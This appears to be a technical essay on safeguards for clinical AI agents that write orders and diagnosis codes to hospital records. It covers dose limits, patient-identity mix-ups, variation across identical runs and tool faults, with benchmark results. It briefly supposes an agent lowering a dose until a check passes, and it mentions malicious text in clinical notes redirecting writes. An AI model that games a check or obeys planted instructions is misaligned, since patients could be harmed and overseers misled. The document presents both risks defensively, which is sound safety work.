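The barcode scan worked as designed. It compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the order, so it can catch the wrong tablet but not a wrong order. The robot's packing had the same limitation. An agent's harness can easily repeat this mistake. If it reads an order back from the record system and confirms that the dose matches the payload, it has checked only that the write succeeded, not whether the dose is safe. A useful check needs information from outside the order, such as the patient's weight, the drug's usual range or the clinician's original request.

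### Checks for a dose field

The most direct remedy is to build the unit into the field. If a tool's parameter is called `dose_mg` and the tool has no unit setting, 160 can only mean 160 mg. An order by weight should go through a separate parameter, `dose_mg_per_kg`, with the harness calculating the total and showing both figures. If a tool does have a unit setting, carrying over the unit from the last entry is the worst choice, and leaving it blank until somebody chooses one is safer. The basic FHIR definition allows a dose with a value and no unit, so following it isn't enough to prevent unit errors.

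A fixed unit doesn't help if the model miscalculates the number, so the field also needs limits. UCSF's alerts were soft, so a person could dismiss them, whereas a hard limit blocks the order. Almost any hard limit would have stopped the order for 38½ tablets, but, as with potassium, a limit loose enough to allow ordinary orders misses smaller errors.

*Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a pediatric ordering system in which a doctor who enters a dose outside the permitted range must retype the dose before the order can proceed. This works for people because they seldom make the same typing error twice. It would be useless for an agent because a language model can easily repeat its own wrong number. An equivalent check for an agent would use code to recalculate the dose from inputs that the harness fetched independently.

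Dose limits depend on body weight, especially for children, so a wrong weight changes the limit along with the dose. If the record shows pounds as kilograms, the dose and the permitted maximum both rise by a factor of 2.2 and the check passes. Adding an absolute maximum that ignores weight and a check on the weight when somebody enters it would catch many such cases. A screenshot in the State of Oregon's *EPIC Weight Alert* shows a hospital system displaying "Is this the right weight?" after someone entered 5.2 kg for a 14-month-old girl with a projected weight of 10 kg.

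Missing or outdated weights also cause many alerts. *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose* describes a hospital whose software produced 64,921 alerts, or 178 a day. In 57% of them, the patient had no recorded weight or only an old one. A pharmacist spent about half an hour a day reviewing the alerts and sent doctors 532 recommendations, about one for every 122 alerts. An agent's harness could prevent most of these alerts by blocking weight-based orders until the record contains a recent weight.

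The evidence that alerts alone prevent bad doses is modest. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* cites a US hospital where dosing alerts for psychiatric drugs reduced tenfold errors from 5% to 3%, and notes that clinicians override alerts as often as they did a decade earlier. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, found that clinicians overrode dose alerts, among others, in large numbers. It recommends raising the threshold for triggering alerts and regularly revising the most frequent ones.

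A hospital can apply stricter dose checks to an agent than to doctors, because blocking an agent's order doesn't interrupt a busy person at the bedside. The harness can reject a dose outside the usual range and return the reason, so that the agent can check its inputs and try again. But the agent might just lower the dose until the order goes through, so the harness should require each retry to start from the source values and should send a second rejection to a pharmacist.

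## The right code in the wrong chart: an experiment on patient identity

A dose check that uses the patient's weight works only if the weight belongs to that patient, and documents sometimes end up in the wrong chart. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, collected 65 reports of errors in selecting or managing a patient's record. In one, someone had uploaded a consent form for an operation to another patient's file.

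In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, Klang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents notice such a mix-up while copying diagnosis codes and found that they rarely did. The team published this preprint in a journal in 2026 as *Clinical agents fail silently on patient identity*.

### Ten visits, one of them altered

The team built a simulated record system from the emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, a public collection of real hospital records with the names removed. Each visit had a header with patient details and ICD-10 diagnosis codes. An agent received ten visits by the same patient and had to copy the codes into the patient's record using two tools, Extract and Store. If it was uncertain, it could store "UNKNOWN" instead of a code.

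Each model worked on an unaltered batch and on three batches with one altered visit. In the first of these, the visit had a complete header from another patient. In the second, one digit of the medical record number was different, and in the third, the patient's age had shifted. The table shows how often three of the six models flagged the altered visit:

| Model | Header from another patient | One digit of record number changed | Age shifted |
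|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 4.4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5-chat | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other three models rarely stored "UNKNOWN" either.

The alterations differ in seriousness. An agent that copies a code from another patient's header gives this patient somebody else's diagnosis. When only one digit of the patient's number has changed, the visit is still the patient's own and the copied code is right, but the agent can't know that, because two patients' numbers may differ by a single digit. The age shift is the weakest test because people get older between visits, so a different age is suspicious only if it doesn't fit the dates.

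GPT-4.1's 17.4% probably reflects real detections, because it never stored "UNKNOWN" in the other altered batches, as it would have if it were doing so at random. But in about five runs out of six, it missed a header that belonged to a different person.

The six models made 1.2 million tool calls. If each visit took one call to each tool, that is about 2,500 batches for each combination of model and batch type, so luck can't explain the zeros. But every batch repeated the same task, so the large number of calls doesn't make the test any broader.

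GPT-5-chat also left out its response in 12.6% of cases. A missing code is safer than a wrong one, but the chart doesn't show why it is missing. A harness can detect the gap if it counts ten visits going in and nine codes coming out, but those counts don't show whether the model detected a possible mix-up or skipped a line.

The batches may have made the task harder. In the experiment with up to 80 tasks at once, Klang and colleagues found that a single agent made many more errors as the batch grew. But the batch also helps here, because the agent can compare the altered header with nine that agree. An agent that received one visit at a time would have nothing to compare the header with unless the harness supplied the patient's identifier.

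### Why the write passes every earlier check

Suppose the agent is working on patient 12345, and one header in the batch belongs to patient 67890, who has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In a FHIR system, the resulting write might look like this:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Condition",
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/12345" },
  "code": { "system": "ICD-10", "code": "I48.91" }
}
```

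The payload parses and contains a patient and a code, both of the right type. The patient exists, and I48.91 is a real code for atrial fibrillation, copied correctly. The error is that the code is attached to the wrong patient, which a validator that receives only the payload cannot detect. Klang and colleagues call this misbinding, as opposed to miscoding.

The software has to compare the header with both the request and the payload, because the only evidence of the error is in the header. Comparing just the payload with the request caught every wrong patient in Ghafouri's experiment, but it misses this error because both are for patient 12345.

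### Would an instruction to check have helped?

The preprint's title is a little unfair to the agents. Their instructions were to copy codes, and an agent that copies one from the altered header has followed them. The "UNKNOWN" option was for uncertainty, but when the code is legible, there may be nothing uncertain about the task the agent was given. A person with the same instructions could easily miss a changed digit, though most people would probably stop if the header belonged to a different patient.

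The objection weakens the claim that agents are indifferent to patient identity, but it does much less to show that they are safe. A hospital can't list in a prompt everything that might be wrong with a chart, and an agent that detects only the listed problems will miss the others.

The batches had different records but the same instructions, so they can't show how much an explicit instruction to check identity would have helped. Other experiments suggest it would help, but not enough to rely on.

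The most encouraging evidence comes from Ghafouri, whose language-model judges caught nearly every wrong patient. She gave the judges three kinds of instruction: a general request to assess correctness and safety, a request to examine each step, and a safety checklist that included patient identity. When an error left the final answer unchanged, judges given the full run flagged faulty runs more often than correct ones, by 80 percentage points under the general request and 83 under the checklist. So a model can detect a wrong identifier when looking for errors is its only job, and the wording of the request matters little. But an agent has to look for errors while doing other work, and Ghafouri's judges could also find the right identifier in the task itself.

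Reminders have a smaller effect on models that are making the decisions themselves. In *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, Nordqvist (2026) reports on an experiment led by Mount Sinai with 20 models and prepared clinical instructions. Brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, which is useful, but about three-fifths of these choices remained. The experiment didn't concern patient identity, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

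GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-chat date from 2025 and answer without reasoning at length first. Newer models may do better, but apparently no one has repeated the identity test on them. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) provides the nearest recent evidence. It tested agents on cases with misleading documents, such as a letter from another hospital that named the wrong side for a patient's collapsed lung. Even with rule-based checks and a language model reviewing the agents' work, about 17% of the misleading cases ended in a high-severity error.

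The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, equally often whether or not the run ended in a serious error. An agent can therefore read a false document without relying on it. But 58% of the serious errors in written statements cited the document as their source. In the collapsed lung case, the checks blocked one model's summary four times, which kept it out of the record even though the model kept getting it wrong.

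### Clinicians also order for the wrong patient

According to *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians place more than 99.9% of orders for the correct patient. The rest amount to about 600,000 wrong-patient orders a year in the United States. In emergency departments, where staff constantly switch between patients, as many as 2 in 1,000 orders may be for the wrong patient.

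The human error rate isn't directly comparable with GPT-4.1's failure to flag 82.6% of swapped headers, because the human rate is a share of all orders and GPT-4.1's is a share of visits that the researchers had already altered. If one document in 1,000 were in the wrong chart, an agent that copied from all of them without checking whose they were would enter a wrong diagnosis for one document in 1,000, which is close to the human error rate for orders. The experiment therefore shows that agents would pass on most mix-ups made by somebody else, which they can do at great speed, but not that they confuse patients more often than clinicians do.

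Hospitals use a method called retract-and-reorder to estimate how often clinicians place orders for the wrong patient. Software searches the record system for an order that a clinician places, cancels within minutes and then places again for a different patient. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), a review of 15 papers, found that this was one of the main methods in use. It finds only errors that the clinician noticed. An agent that doesn't notice its error won't cancel the order, so a hospital that monitored its agents this way could record none of their wrong-patient orders.

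Adelman and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, used the method in a randomised trial with about 4,000 clinicians in New York. One group saw an alert with the patient's identity and had to confirm it before ordering. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age. A third ordered as usual. Compared with usual ordering, the odds of a retract-and-reorder event were 16% lower with the alert and 40% lower with re-entry.

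The difference makes sense because a busy doctor can click "confirm" without reading the name, but can't type a patient's initials and age without thinking about who the patient is. Even so, more than half of the errors remained.

Photographs may do about as well with less effort. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of these events in a children's hospital system when the record displayed the patient's photo. An earlier cohort study of more than 2.5 million orders also found fewer errors with photos. Neither study assigned photos at random, so patients with a photo may have differed in other ways. For example, a patient who arrives unconscious is probably less likely to have a photo and more likely to be in a crowded emergency department.

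None of these measures suits an agent. A model asked to re-enter an identity could repeat its mistake, as it could when retyping a dose. An agent that reads only codes and numbers can't use a photograph. But software can compare two numbers in every record without tiring, and no hospital could ask its doctors to do that.

### Letting software keep track of the patient

The first part of the remedy is to take the identifier out of the model's hands. When a clinician opens a chart, or an overnight job reaches the next patient on its list, the harness stores that patient's identifier for the session. The tools it offers the model have no patient parameter, so a call to store a diagnosis contains only the code:

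`{"tool": "store_diagnosis", "parameters": {"code": "I48.91"}}`

The harness adds the identifier and sends the write. Because the model never supplies the identifier, it can't mistype it, and a malicious sentence hidden in a clinical note can't make it write to another chart.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* requires the model to supply a patient identifier in every call to any of its 18 tools. That is a reasonable way to test a model, but in a hospital every call would be a chance to identify the wrong patient. Scale AI's CliniCARE-Bench instead gives agents tools limited to the one patient whose chart they are reading.

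However, binding the identifier would not have helped with the swapped headers. The agent was already writing the codes to the patient it was working on, but one of the codes belonged to somebody else. Binding only controls where the agent writes, so the harness also needs to control what the agent reads. It should compare each document's identifier with the session's before passing the document to the model, and withhold the document if they differ. This check takes one line of code and would catch every changed digit, including those that GPT-4.1 never flagged. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a review that discusses Klang's experiment, also calls for deterministic checks on patient identifiers before the agent acts.

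Scanned letters and free text are harder to check because the patient's number isn't in a fixed field. The model could copy the number it finds into a separate parameter for the harness to compare, but it might instead write the number of the patient already in its context. It is safer for other software to extract the number before the model is given the patient's identity.

Telepatia's *Patient Mismatch Guard*, part of a product that inserts notes into hospital records, is a commercial version of the check before a write. Before each insertion, the software rereads the patient's name from the open chart, compares it with the patient in the session and blocks the insertion if they differ. Rereading the name matters because the user may have switched charts since the session began.

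But the guard compares names, so it can't separate two patients called Maria Garcia, and it lets the note through if the name is missing. Telepatia chose this so that harmless differences, such as accents and word order, wouldn't interrupt doctors. For an agent, it is better to compare record numbers and block the write if either number is missing. The harness can hold the blocked write until a person has looked at it.

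The session can also be wrong. One physician in the Swiss survey clicked on a patient's name, went to the data and only later realised that the previous patient's record was still open. An agent launched from that screen would start with the wrong identifier, and every later comparison would succeed. Only information from outside the session, such as a scan of the patient's wristband, could expose the error. A faulty tool may also return another patient's data, which the harness can detect only if the data include a patient identifier.

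Strict comparison can reject a document for the right patient when that patient has several numbers. In England, the main safeguard against misidentification is the NHS number, whose last digit is calculated from the other nine so that software can detect any single wrong digit. But HSSIB, the country's health safety investigator, found that staff sometimes use it little or not at all, and that the risk of a mix-up is higher when patients move between organisations. A letter from another hospital may therefore carry that hospital's own number, and a harness that compared only numbers would reject it.

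*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes US guidance that includes a master patient index, a central list of patients' record numbers and personal details. The harness could look up an unfamiliar number in such an index before rejecting a document. If the number isn't there, a person has to decide whether the document is about someone else or about the same patient under a number new to the hospital.

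## Same patient, different order: repeating identical runs

An agent locked to the right chart may still place different orders each time it runs. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each and compared the orders as well as the scores. The inputs were identical every time, whereas the repeated CURE-Bench questions may have listed their options in a different order. The team tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two temperature settings each, for 1,000 runs in all. With Llama at the higher temperature, every task that produced an order in any run produced different orders across runs.

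### Temperature

A model's token probabilities start out as scores, which the software divides by the temperature, T, before it draws a token at random:

`probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens`

Suppose only two clinical codes are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the lower-scoring code 27% of the time. This falls to 19% at 0.7 and to about once in 500 million draws at 0.05. At zero, the software always picks the higher-scoring code.

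An order contains many such choices. If ten of them are as uncertain as this one, the software picks the most likely option all ten times in only 12% of runs at a temperature of 0.7. A very low temperature doesn't help when two options are nearly tied. With scores of 2 and 1.99, the second code still comes up 45% of the time at a temperature of 0.05. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how models explain childhood obesity, suggests that near-ties like this are why models changed their answers to identical prompts. In a chatbot this may change only the wording, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that in an agent it can lead to a different tool call.

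Bellibatlu's team used temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. MedAgentBench specifies zero, but at zero the team's computer returned the same text every time, leaving no variation to measure. That was true only while the computer handled one request at a time. A busy server processes several users' requests together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the word the model outputs when two are almost equally likely.

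The team tested this by sending prompts at temperature zero alongside other traffic. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings 20 times, and four combinations produced more than one version of the text. In one of the four, the answers all recommended the same urgent action but differed on which kind of shock was the cause. None of the prompts involved placing an order, but a hospital still can't assume that an agent will give the same output every time because its temperature is set to zero.

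### When two orders count as the same

Two payloads can differ in ways that don't matter, such as a timestamp or the spelling of a label. A comparison of raw text would exaggerate the differences, while a comparison of pass or fail would miss most of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat the five runs of a task as a group and ask four questions about it:

- Does the set of orders differ between runs? This comparison covers the whole payload and the web address that the agent sent it to, and a run with no order counts as different from a run with one.
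- Is an order sometimes missing, so that some runs place one and others place none?
- Do the orders go to different addresses?
- Does the clinical content change, meaning the code, the recorded value, the drug or the dose? Here the team ignored timestamps, workflow status and the readable label beside a code.

They asked these questions only about groups in which at least one run placed an order. For the last two questions, they compared only the runs that placed one.

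All four have the drawback that more reruns give an agent more chances to differ. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs of the same system all agree only about 43% of the time.

Pairwise disagreement avoids the problem. It is the share of pairs of runs in each group whose orders differ, averaged over the groups. In Khatchadourian's example, the expected figure is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, for any number of runs from two up. If four of five runs agree and one differs, four of the ten pairs differ, so the group's disagreement is 40%.

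### What the agents ordered

The table counts task groups, except in the last two rows. The verdict is MedAgentBench's own pass or fail.

| | Qwen3-4B at 0.05 | Qwen3-4B at 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with any order, out of 50 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Set of orders differs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order sometimes missing | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Address differs | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
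| Clinical content differs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Verdict differs | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |
| Runs passed, all 50 groups | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

The most worrying result is that Llama changed the clinical content in 28 of the 43 groups. Of these, 23 differed in a code, 18 in a recorded value, 5 in the drug and 3 in the dose, and some differed in more than one way. The real proportion is higher, because seven of the 43 groups had only one run with an order and so could not be compared.

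In one of these groups, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. In one run, it entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers. In another, it entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number. That entry would suggest severe hypertension in a patient whose pressure is normal. In a third run, it correctly entered 77 as the diastolic pressure. In a magnesium task, the agent requested a gram of the drug in one run but wrote an Observation in another, which does not order medication.

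The 26 groups with a missing order are harder to interpret. They contain 130 runs, of which 72 placed no order. In 61 of those 72, the agent declared itself finished, so nothing in the transcript would alert anyone. But three of the five task types call for an order only if a lab result is low or out of date, so the count doesn't show whether some runs left out a needed order or others placed an unneeded one. If, as Ghafouri found, almost no tasks need a drug order, the runs that ordered no potassium or magnesium were usually right. Still, at least three of the 26 groups must come from the two task types that always need an order.

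Qwen varied much less, and only in referrals to an orthopaedic surgeon, a task it never passed. It recorded blood pressures correctly in all 100 runs, with the same payload each time. Llama at 0.05 also recorded them identically, but wrongly on every run. Consistency therefore doesn't prove accuracy, and a harness that runs an agent twice and accepts any order that matches would have let all of Llama's blood pressures through.

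### Two addresses, two replies

It might seem pedantic to count a different address as a different order. A payload names its own resource type, so a server could in principle work out where it belongs. Bellibatlu's team settled the question by sending one payload, a ServiceRequest, to two addresses on the record server that comes with MedAgentBench:

| Request | Server's reply |
|---|---|
| `POST /fhir/ServiceRequest` | 201 Created |
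| `POST /fhir/` | 400 Bad Request |

The first request created an order, which the team then deleted, and the second created nothing. But during the benchmark, the harness forwards no writes and reports success for both requests.

The grader was stricter than the harness. None of the 251 runs that passed had sent an order to an address the server would refuse, so misrouting didn't inflate the scores. But the benchmark can't show whether an agent would try the other address after reading "400 Bad Request".

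MedAgentBench does not execute writes because its server takes about 90 seconds to restart. That delay is a reason not to store accepted orders, but a refused order changes nothing on the server and requires no restart. The harness could therefore pass refusals on to the agent in almost no extra time.

Qwen lost some orders in a different way. In three of the referral groups at 0.7, it placed the referral in four runs out of five. In the other run, the payload didn't parse, and the agent repeated the same malformed construction when it tried again. Catching the error doesn't help the patient if the model keeps repeating it. A harness could compare each retry with the text it has just rejected. If the same fault recurs, it should stop and tell a clinician that the referral has not gone out.

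### How far the result extends

At temperature 0.7, the orders changed but the verdict did not in 22 of Llama's 43 groups and in all ten of Qwen's varying groups. Across both models and both temperatures, 38 groups had different orders and a constant verdict, and 36 of them failed all five runs. The other two passed every time, but only the label beside the code had changed, for instance from "Orthopaedic surgical referral" to "Orthopedic surgery referral".

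So no group both passed every run and changed what it ordered. As Bellibatlu and colleagues say, the experiment shows that weak agents fail in varying ways, not that agents capable of a task do it differently each time. The variation in failures still matters because a missing referral, a refused one and a diastolic pressure of 118 all score zero but pose different risks to a patient and need different repairs.

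The models, with about 4 and 8 billion weights, are also far less capable than frontier models. The team chose them because a hospital that can't send records to an outside company could run them on its own machines. To save memory, the team used quantised versions, which store each weight in fewer bits, in this case four. To see whether quantisation caused the variation, they reran Qwen at temperature 0.7 with eight bits per weight. All ten groups that had varied before varied again, but differently. The address no longer differed in any of them, an order was now sometimes missing in all ten, and the clinical content changed in three.

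The agents used MedAgentBench's original interface. The typed tools that Chen and colleagues built for version 2 would probably eliminate the wrong addresses, but they would do less to stop agents from putting a systolic value in a diastolic field.

The 50 tasks also come from only five types, and tasks of the same type tend to have similar results. When Bellibatlu's team accounted for this, the plausible range for the share of groups that varied ran from 0 to 100% in two of the four set-ups. The rates in the table therefore describe these runs and predict little about other agents.

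### Larger models

No published test appears to have compared a frontier model's clinical orders across identical runs, but several have measured whether larger models succeed on every run. On *PhysicianBench*, whose server executes the agent's writes, GPT-5.5 completed 46% of tasks in a single attempt but only 28% in all three runs. If the 46% is an average over the same three runs, about two-fifths of its successes were on tasks it failed at least once.

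Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with *χ-Bench* (also written CHI-Bench), a test of healthcare administration. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, completing 28.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 18.7% in all three. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on 30.7% of tasks and every time on 9.3%. The 30.7% figure is not very reassuring for this kind of work, because the agent can't withdraw a submission and try again.

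Size alone doesn't make a model consistent. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), which tests models on questions about patient records, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights answered 20.5% of questions correctly in at least one of four runs, but only 5.2% in all four. Two runs used a temperature of zero and two used 0.6, so the gap partly reflects the difference in temperature.

The best evidence on the tool calls themselves comes from office tasks. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 19 tasks such as finding an email or booking a meeting. Each model did each task ten times at a temperature of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for the parameters. For ambiguous requests, parameter similarity fell to 0.52.

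Yagubyan considers the variation in parameters benign because it didn't predict whether the agent completed the task. Changes in the sequence of tools did predict this. Agents were right 90.2% of the time when the sequence was stable and 61.2% when it wasn't. The finding about parameters is reassuring for a search, which may work equally well with "Alice" or "alice", but much less so for a prescription. Two potassium orders with the same patient and code but different doses, 30 mEq and 20 mEq, share two of four distinct values, so they score 0.5. Two orders that differ only in how they write the date would also score 0.5. The measure can't distinguish a harmless difference from a dangerous one, which is why the clinical study compared codes, values and doses directly.

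Khatchadourian's experiments show that an agent can give the same answer on every run while taking different actions. In a simulated financial data task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision on all three runs in 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. In one case, about a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one had called the tool that escalates the problem to a person. The software also recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a decision in the output, so the agreement may be partly artificial, but the difference in escalation doesn't depend on that label. A clinical equivalent would be three runs that write identical notes recommending a cardiologist, with only one run making the referral.

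The problem persists in newer models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service and general research tasks. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Reasoning models don't let the user set a temperature, so a hospital that uses one can't choose the most repeatable setting. Success still varied a good deal between runs, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The team suggests this may be because larger models know more ways to solve a problem. The consistency measure may also be part of the reason, since it gives full marks to a model that fails a task every time and only 0.36 to one that succeeds four times out of five.

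Models' medical answers also vary between identical runs when no tools are involved. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* put 107 cancer cases to four models four times each. On average, the treatment recommendation differed from the first answer in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro and 30.2% for GPT-4o. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a test of prescribing for kidney disease, Grok gave the same answer to three identical queries in 89% of cases and DeepSeek did so in 60%. If an agent turned such recommendations into orders, the orders would vary at least as much.

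### A sandbox that executes writes

*FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment in which orders do reach a server. Its 43 tasks cover managing appointments and arranging genetic tests. After each task, software checks both the agent's answer and the server's contents, and the server can then return to its starting state. An order sent to the wrong address would leave no entry on the server, so it would fail the check of the server's contents whatever the agent reported.

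Agents can also learn from real replies. The team gave some agents a memory of short notes about earlier attempts, many of them drawn from the server's error messages. These agents chose the wrong tool or resource type less often, and the best version raised success on new tasks by 9.1%.

According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, FHIR-AgentEval ran each task three times but compared only whether the runs succeeded, not what the agents wrote. A hospital could reset a test server before each run, repeat every task five times and compare the stored orders field by field. At 90 seconds per reset, the resets for 1,000 runs would take 25 hours on one machine, or less if split across several.

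A server that stores orders can also reveal duplicates, which are harder to prevent when the agent's output varies between runs. Suppose the request for the potassium order times out after the server has stored the order, and the agent writes it again for 20 mEq instead of 30. A conditional create that searches for the same drug and dose finds no match, so the patient ends up with both orders. The harness should give the order a unique identifier that the server can search for, save the first payload, and resend it unchanged instead of asking the model to write the order again.

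## When the tool itself fails: MedToolFault and MedGuard

A correct tool call can still go wrong if the reply is lost, the server is down, or the server returns outdated results or another patient's. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with such faults, using MedAgentBench tasks on a server that, unlike the original harness, executed the agents' writes. MedToolFault is the set of tasks with these faults. MedGuard is software between the agent and its tools that checks what the tools return and determines whether to resend a write.

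### The six faults

| Fault | What happens | Faulted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed parameter | The server rejects `patient` in a search, though its public description lists `subject` | 152 |
| Temporary outage | The server returns a 503 error that clears on a retry | 255 |
| Stale data | A search returns an old result in place of the latest | 71 |
| Another patient's data | The results include a different patient's observations | 104 |
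| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result from a cache disagrees with the final one | 104 |
| Write with unknown outcome | The reply to an order times out | 120 |

With the renamed parameter, the potassium search `GET /Observation?patient=12345&code=2823-3` fails until the agent changes `patient` to `subject`. An agent can find the new name in the server's description of itself.

In half of the runs with a timeout, the server stores the order but the reply gets lost. In the other half, it stores nothing. The agent receives the same message either way.

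Zhan and colleagues ran each model on 255 fault-free tasks, 60 of which required a write. They then repeated the tasks with each fault that applied, giving 806 faulted runs. They counted a run as faulted even if the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, so the results may understate the damage faults do.

A run is a "safe success" if the agent gives the right answer, makes the required change to the record and makes no forbidden changes. Forbidden changes include duplicate orders, entries for the wrong patient, entries with the wrong content and unnecessary orders. An agent that forgets the potassium order fails the task, but the record counts as safe because the agent made no forbidden change. Ordering potassium twice also fails the task, and the duplicate order makes the record unsafe. Task success and record safety both need to be measured, because an agent that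 does nothing never makes a record unsafe.

### How the guard works

Suppose the agent requests a patient's potassium results. If the server rejects a parameter's name, the guard looks up the right name and substitutes it. If the server is down, the guard retries a limited number of times. The guard fetches the results from the authoritative source and follows page links until it has the whole list. Then it discards observations that belong to another patient, have the wrong code or aren't final, and passes the rest to the agent in the requested order.

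The patient check is the same kind of comparison that would have caught the swapped headers in Klang's experiment. If the guard can't verify the results, it returns a general error message and no data.

The test server gave every agent access to an authoritative source that was always right. A hospital may not have one, and a second search there could return the same stale result as the first.

Writes need a different procedure. Suppose the patient already has an order for 30 mEq of potassium from last week, and the agent now places another. Before sending it, the guard lists the equivalent orders in the chart and finds one. It sends the new order, gets a timeout and lists the orders again:

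- If there are now two, one of them is new. The guard concludes that the server stored the order and doesn't resend it.
- If there is still only one, the guard resends the order once.
- If there are several new orders, or the second search fails, the guard can't establish what happened.

Without the list retrieved before the write, the guard could mistake last week's order for today's. The procedure assumes that nobody else is adding orders to the chart and that new orders appear in searches immediately.

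### Results with and without the guard

The main experiment used eight open models, none with more than 14 billion weights. Qwen3-8B ran both with and without reasoning, which makes nine configurations. On tasks it solved when the tools worked, each configuration failed between 32.2% and 67.8% of the runs with a tool fault. MedGuard raised safe success on those tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

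The table gives safe success on all tasks for five of the models. The last two columns count unsafe records in the 202 faulted runs that required a write.

| Model | No faults | Faults | Faults, with guard | Unsafe, no guard | Unsafe, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
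| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |

Qwen3.5 and Ministral did better with faults and the guard than with no faults and no guard. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because a task to which several faults apply is counted several times in the faulted runs. But the guard also supplies complete, filtered results when the tool is working properly, so it may correct some of the agent's ordinary mistakes.

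The number of unsafe records more than tripled for Phi and rose by about two-fifths for Llama. A likely reason is that a weak agent often gets stuck on a faulty search and never gets to writing a record. When the guard repairs the search, the agent continues and writes something wrong. But weakness can't be the whole explanation, because unsafe records also increased for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, which had the highest success rate.

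With the guard, Ministral's unsafe records fell in the main experiment but rose in a follow-up, in which the team changed the lab values and dates in the tasks so that different decisions became correct. Ministral's safe success rose by 22.9 points in the follow-up, but in the runs that required a write, unsafe records rose from 172 to 307 out of 504. The improvement didn't come from better execution of required writes, and a hospital that looked only at the success rate would have missed the rise in unsafe records.

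### Telling the agent how to recover

Software may be unnecessary if an instruction works as well. Zhan and colleagues therefore gave some agents a checklist for verifying the patient, the data and the outcome of writes. Other agents received the evidence itself, such as the lists of orders before and after a write, but had to draw their own conclusions. The table shows safe success in the faulted runs:

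| Model | No help | Checklist | Evidence | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% |

The checklist helped only Ministral. More surprisingly, agents with the evidence gained only 1 to 9 points, even though they had much of the information the guard uses. So these models mostly had trouble using the evidence rather than finding it. For Llama, the fourth model in this test, the guard had no clear advantage over the checklist.

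The guard still raised success by 14 to 21 points for the same three models when the team limited every agent to 12 calls in total, including the guard's. The extra calls it makes therefore don't fully explain its advantage.

Part of the advantage comes from how the team injected outages. The guard makes a preliminary call before the agent's request, and that call could use up the outage, so the agent's request went through. When the team aimed the outage at the agent's request instead, the guard lowered GPT-OSS's success by 2.75 points. Outages account for 255 of the 806 faulted runs, so the effect could be large. The other parts of the guard seem to work, since removing either the read checks or the write checks lowered success by 5 to 16 points for these three models.

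The checklist came closer to matching the guard on unfamiliar material. The team took 100 questions from FHIR-AgentBench, a separate test that uses real hospital records, and injected five faults into the searches. Out of 500 faulted runs, GPT-OSS answered 133 correctly with no help, 175 with the checklist and 187 with the guard. Qwen3.5 answered 89, 108 and 130. The guard's lead over the checklist was within the margin of error for all four models. Its lead may have been larger on MedAgentBench because the team had developed it on other MedAgentBench tasks of the same ten types.

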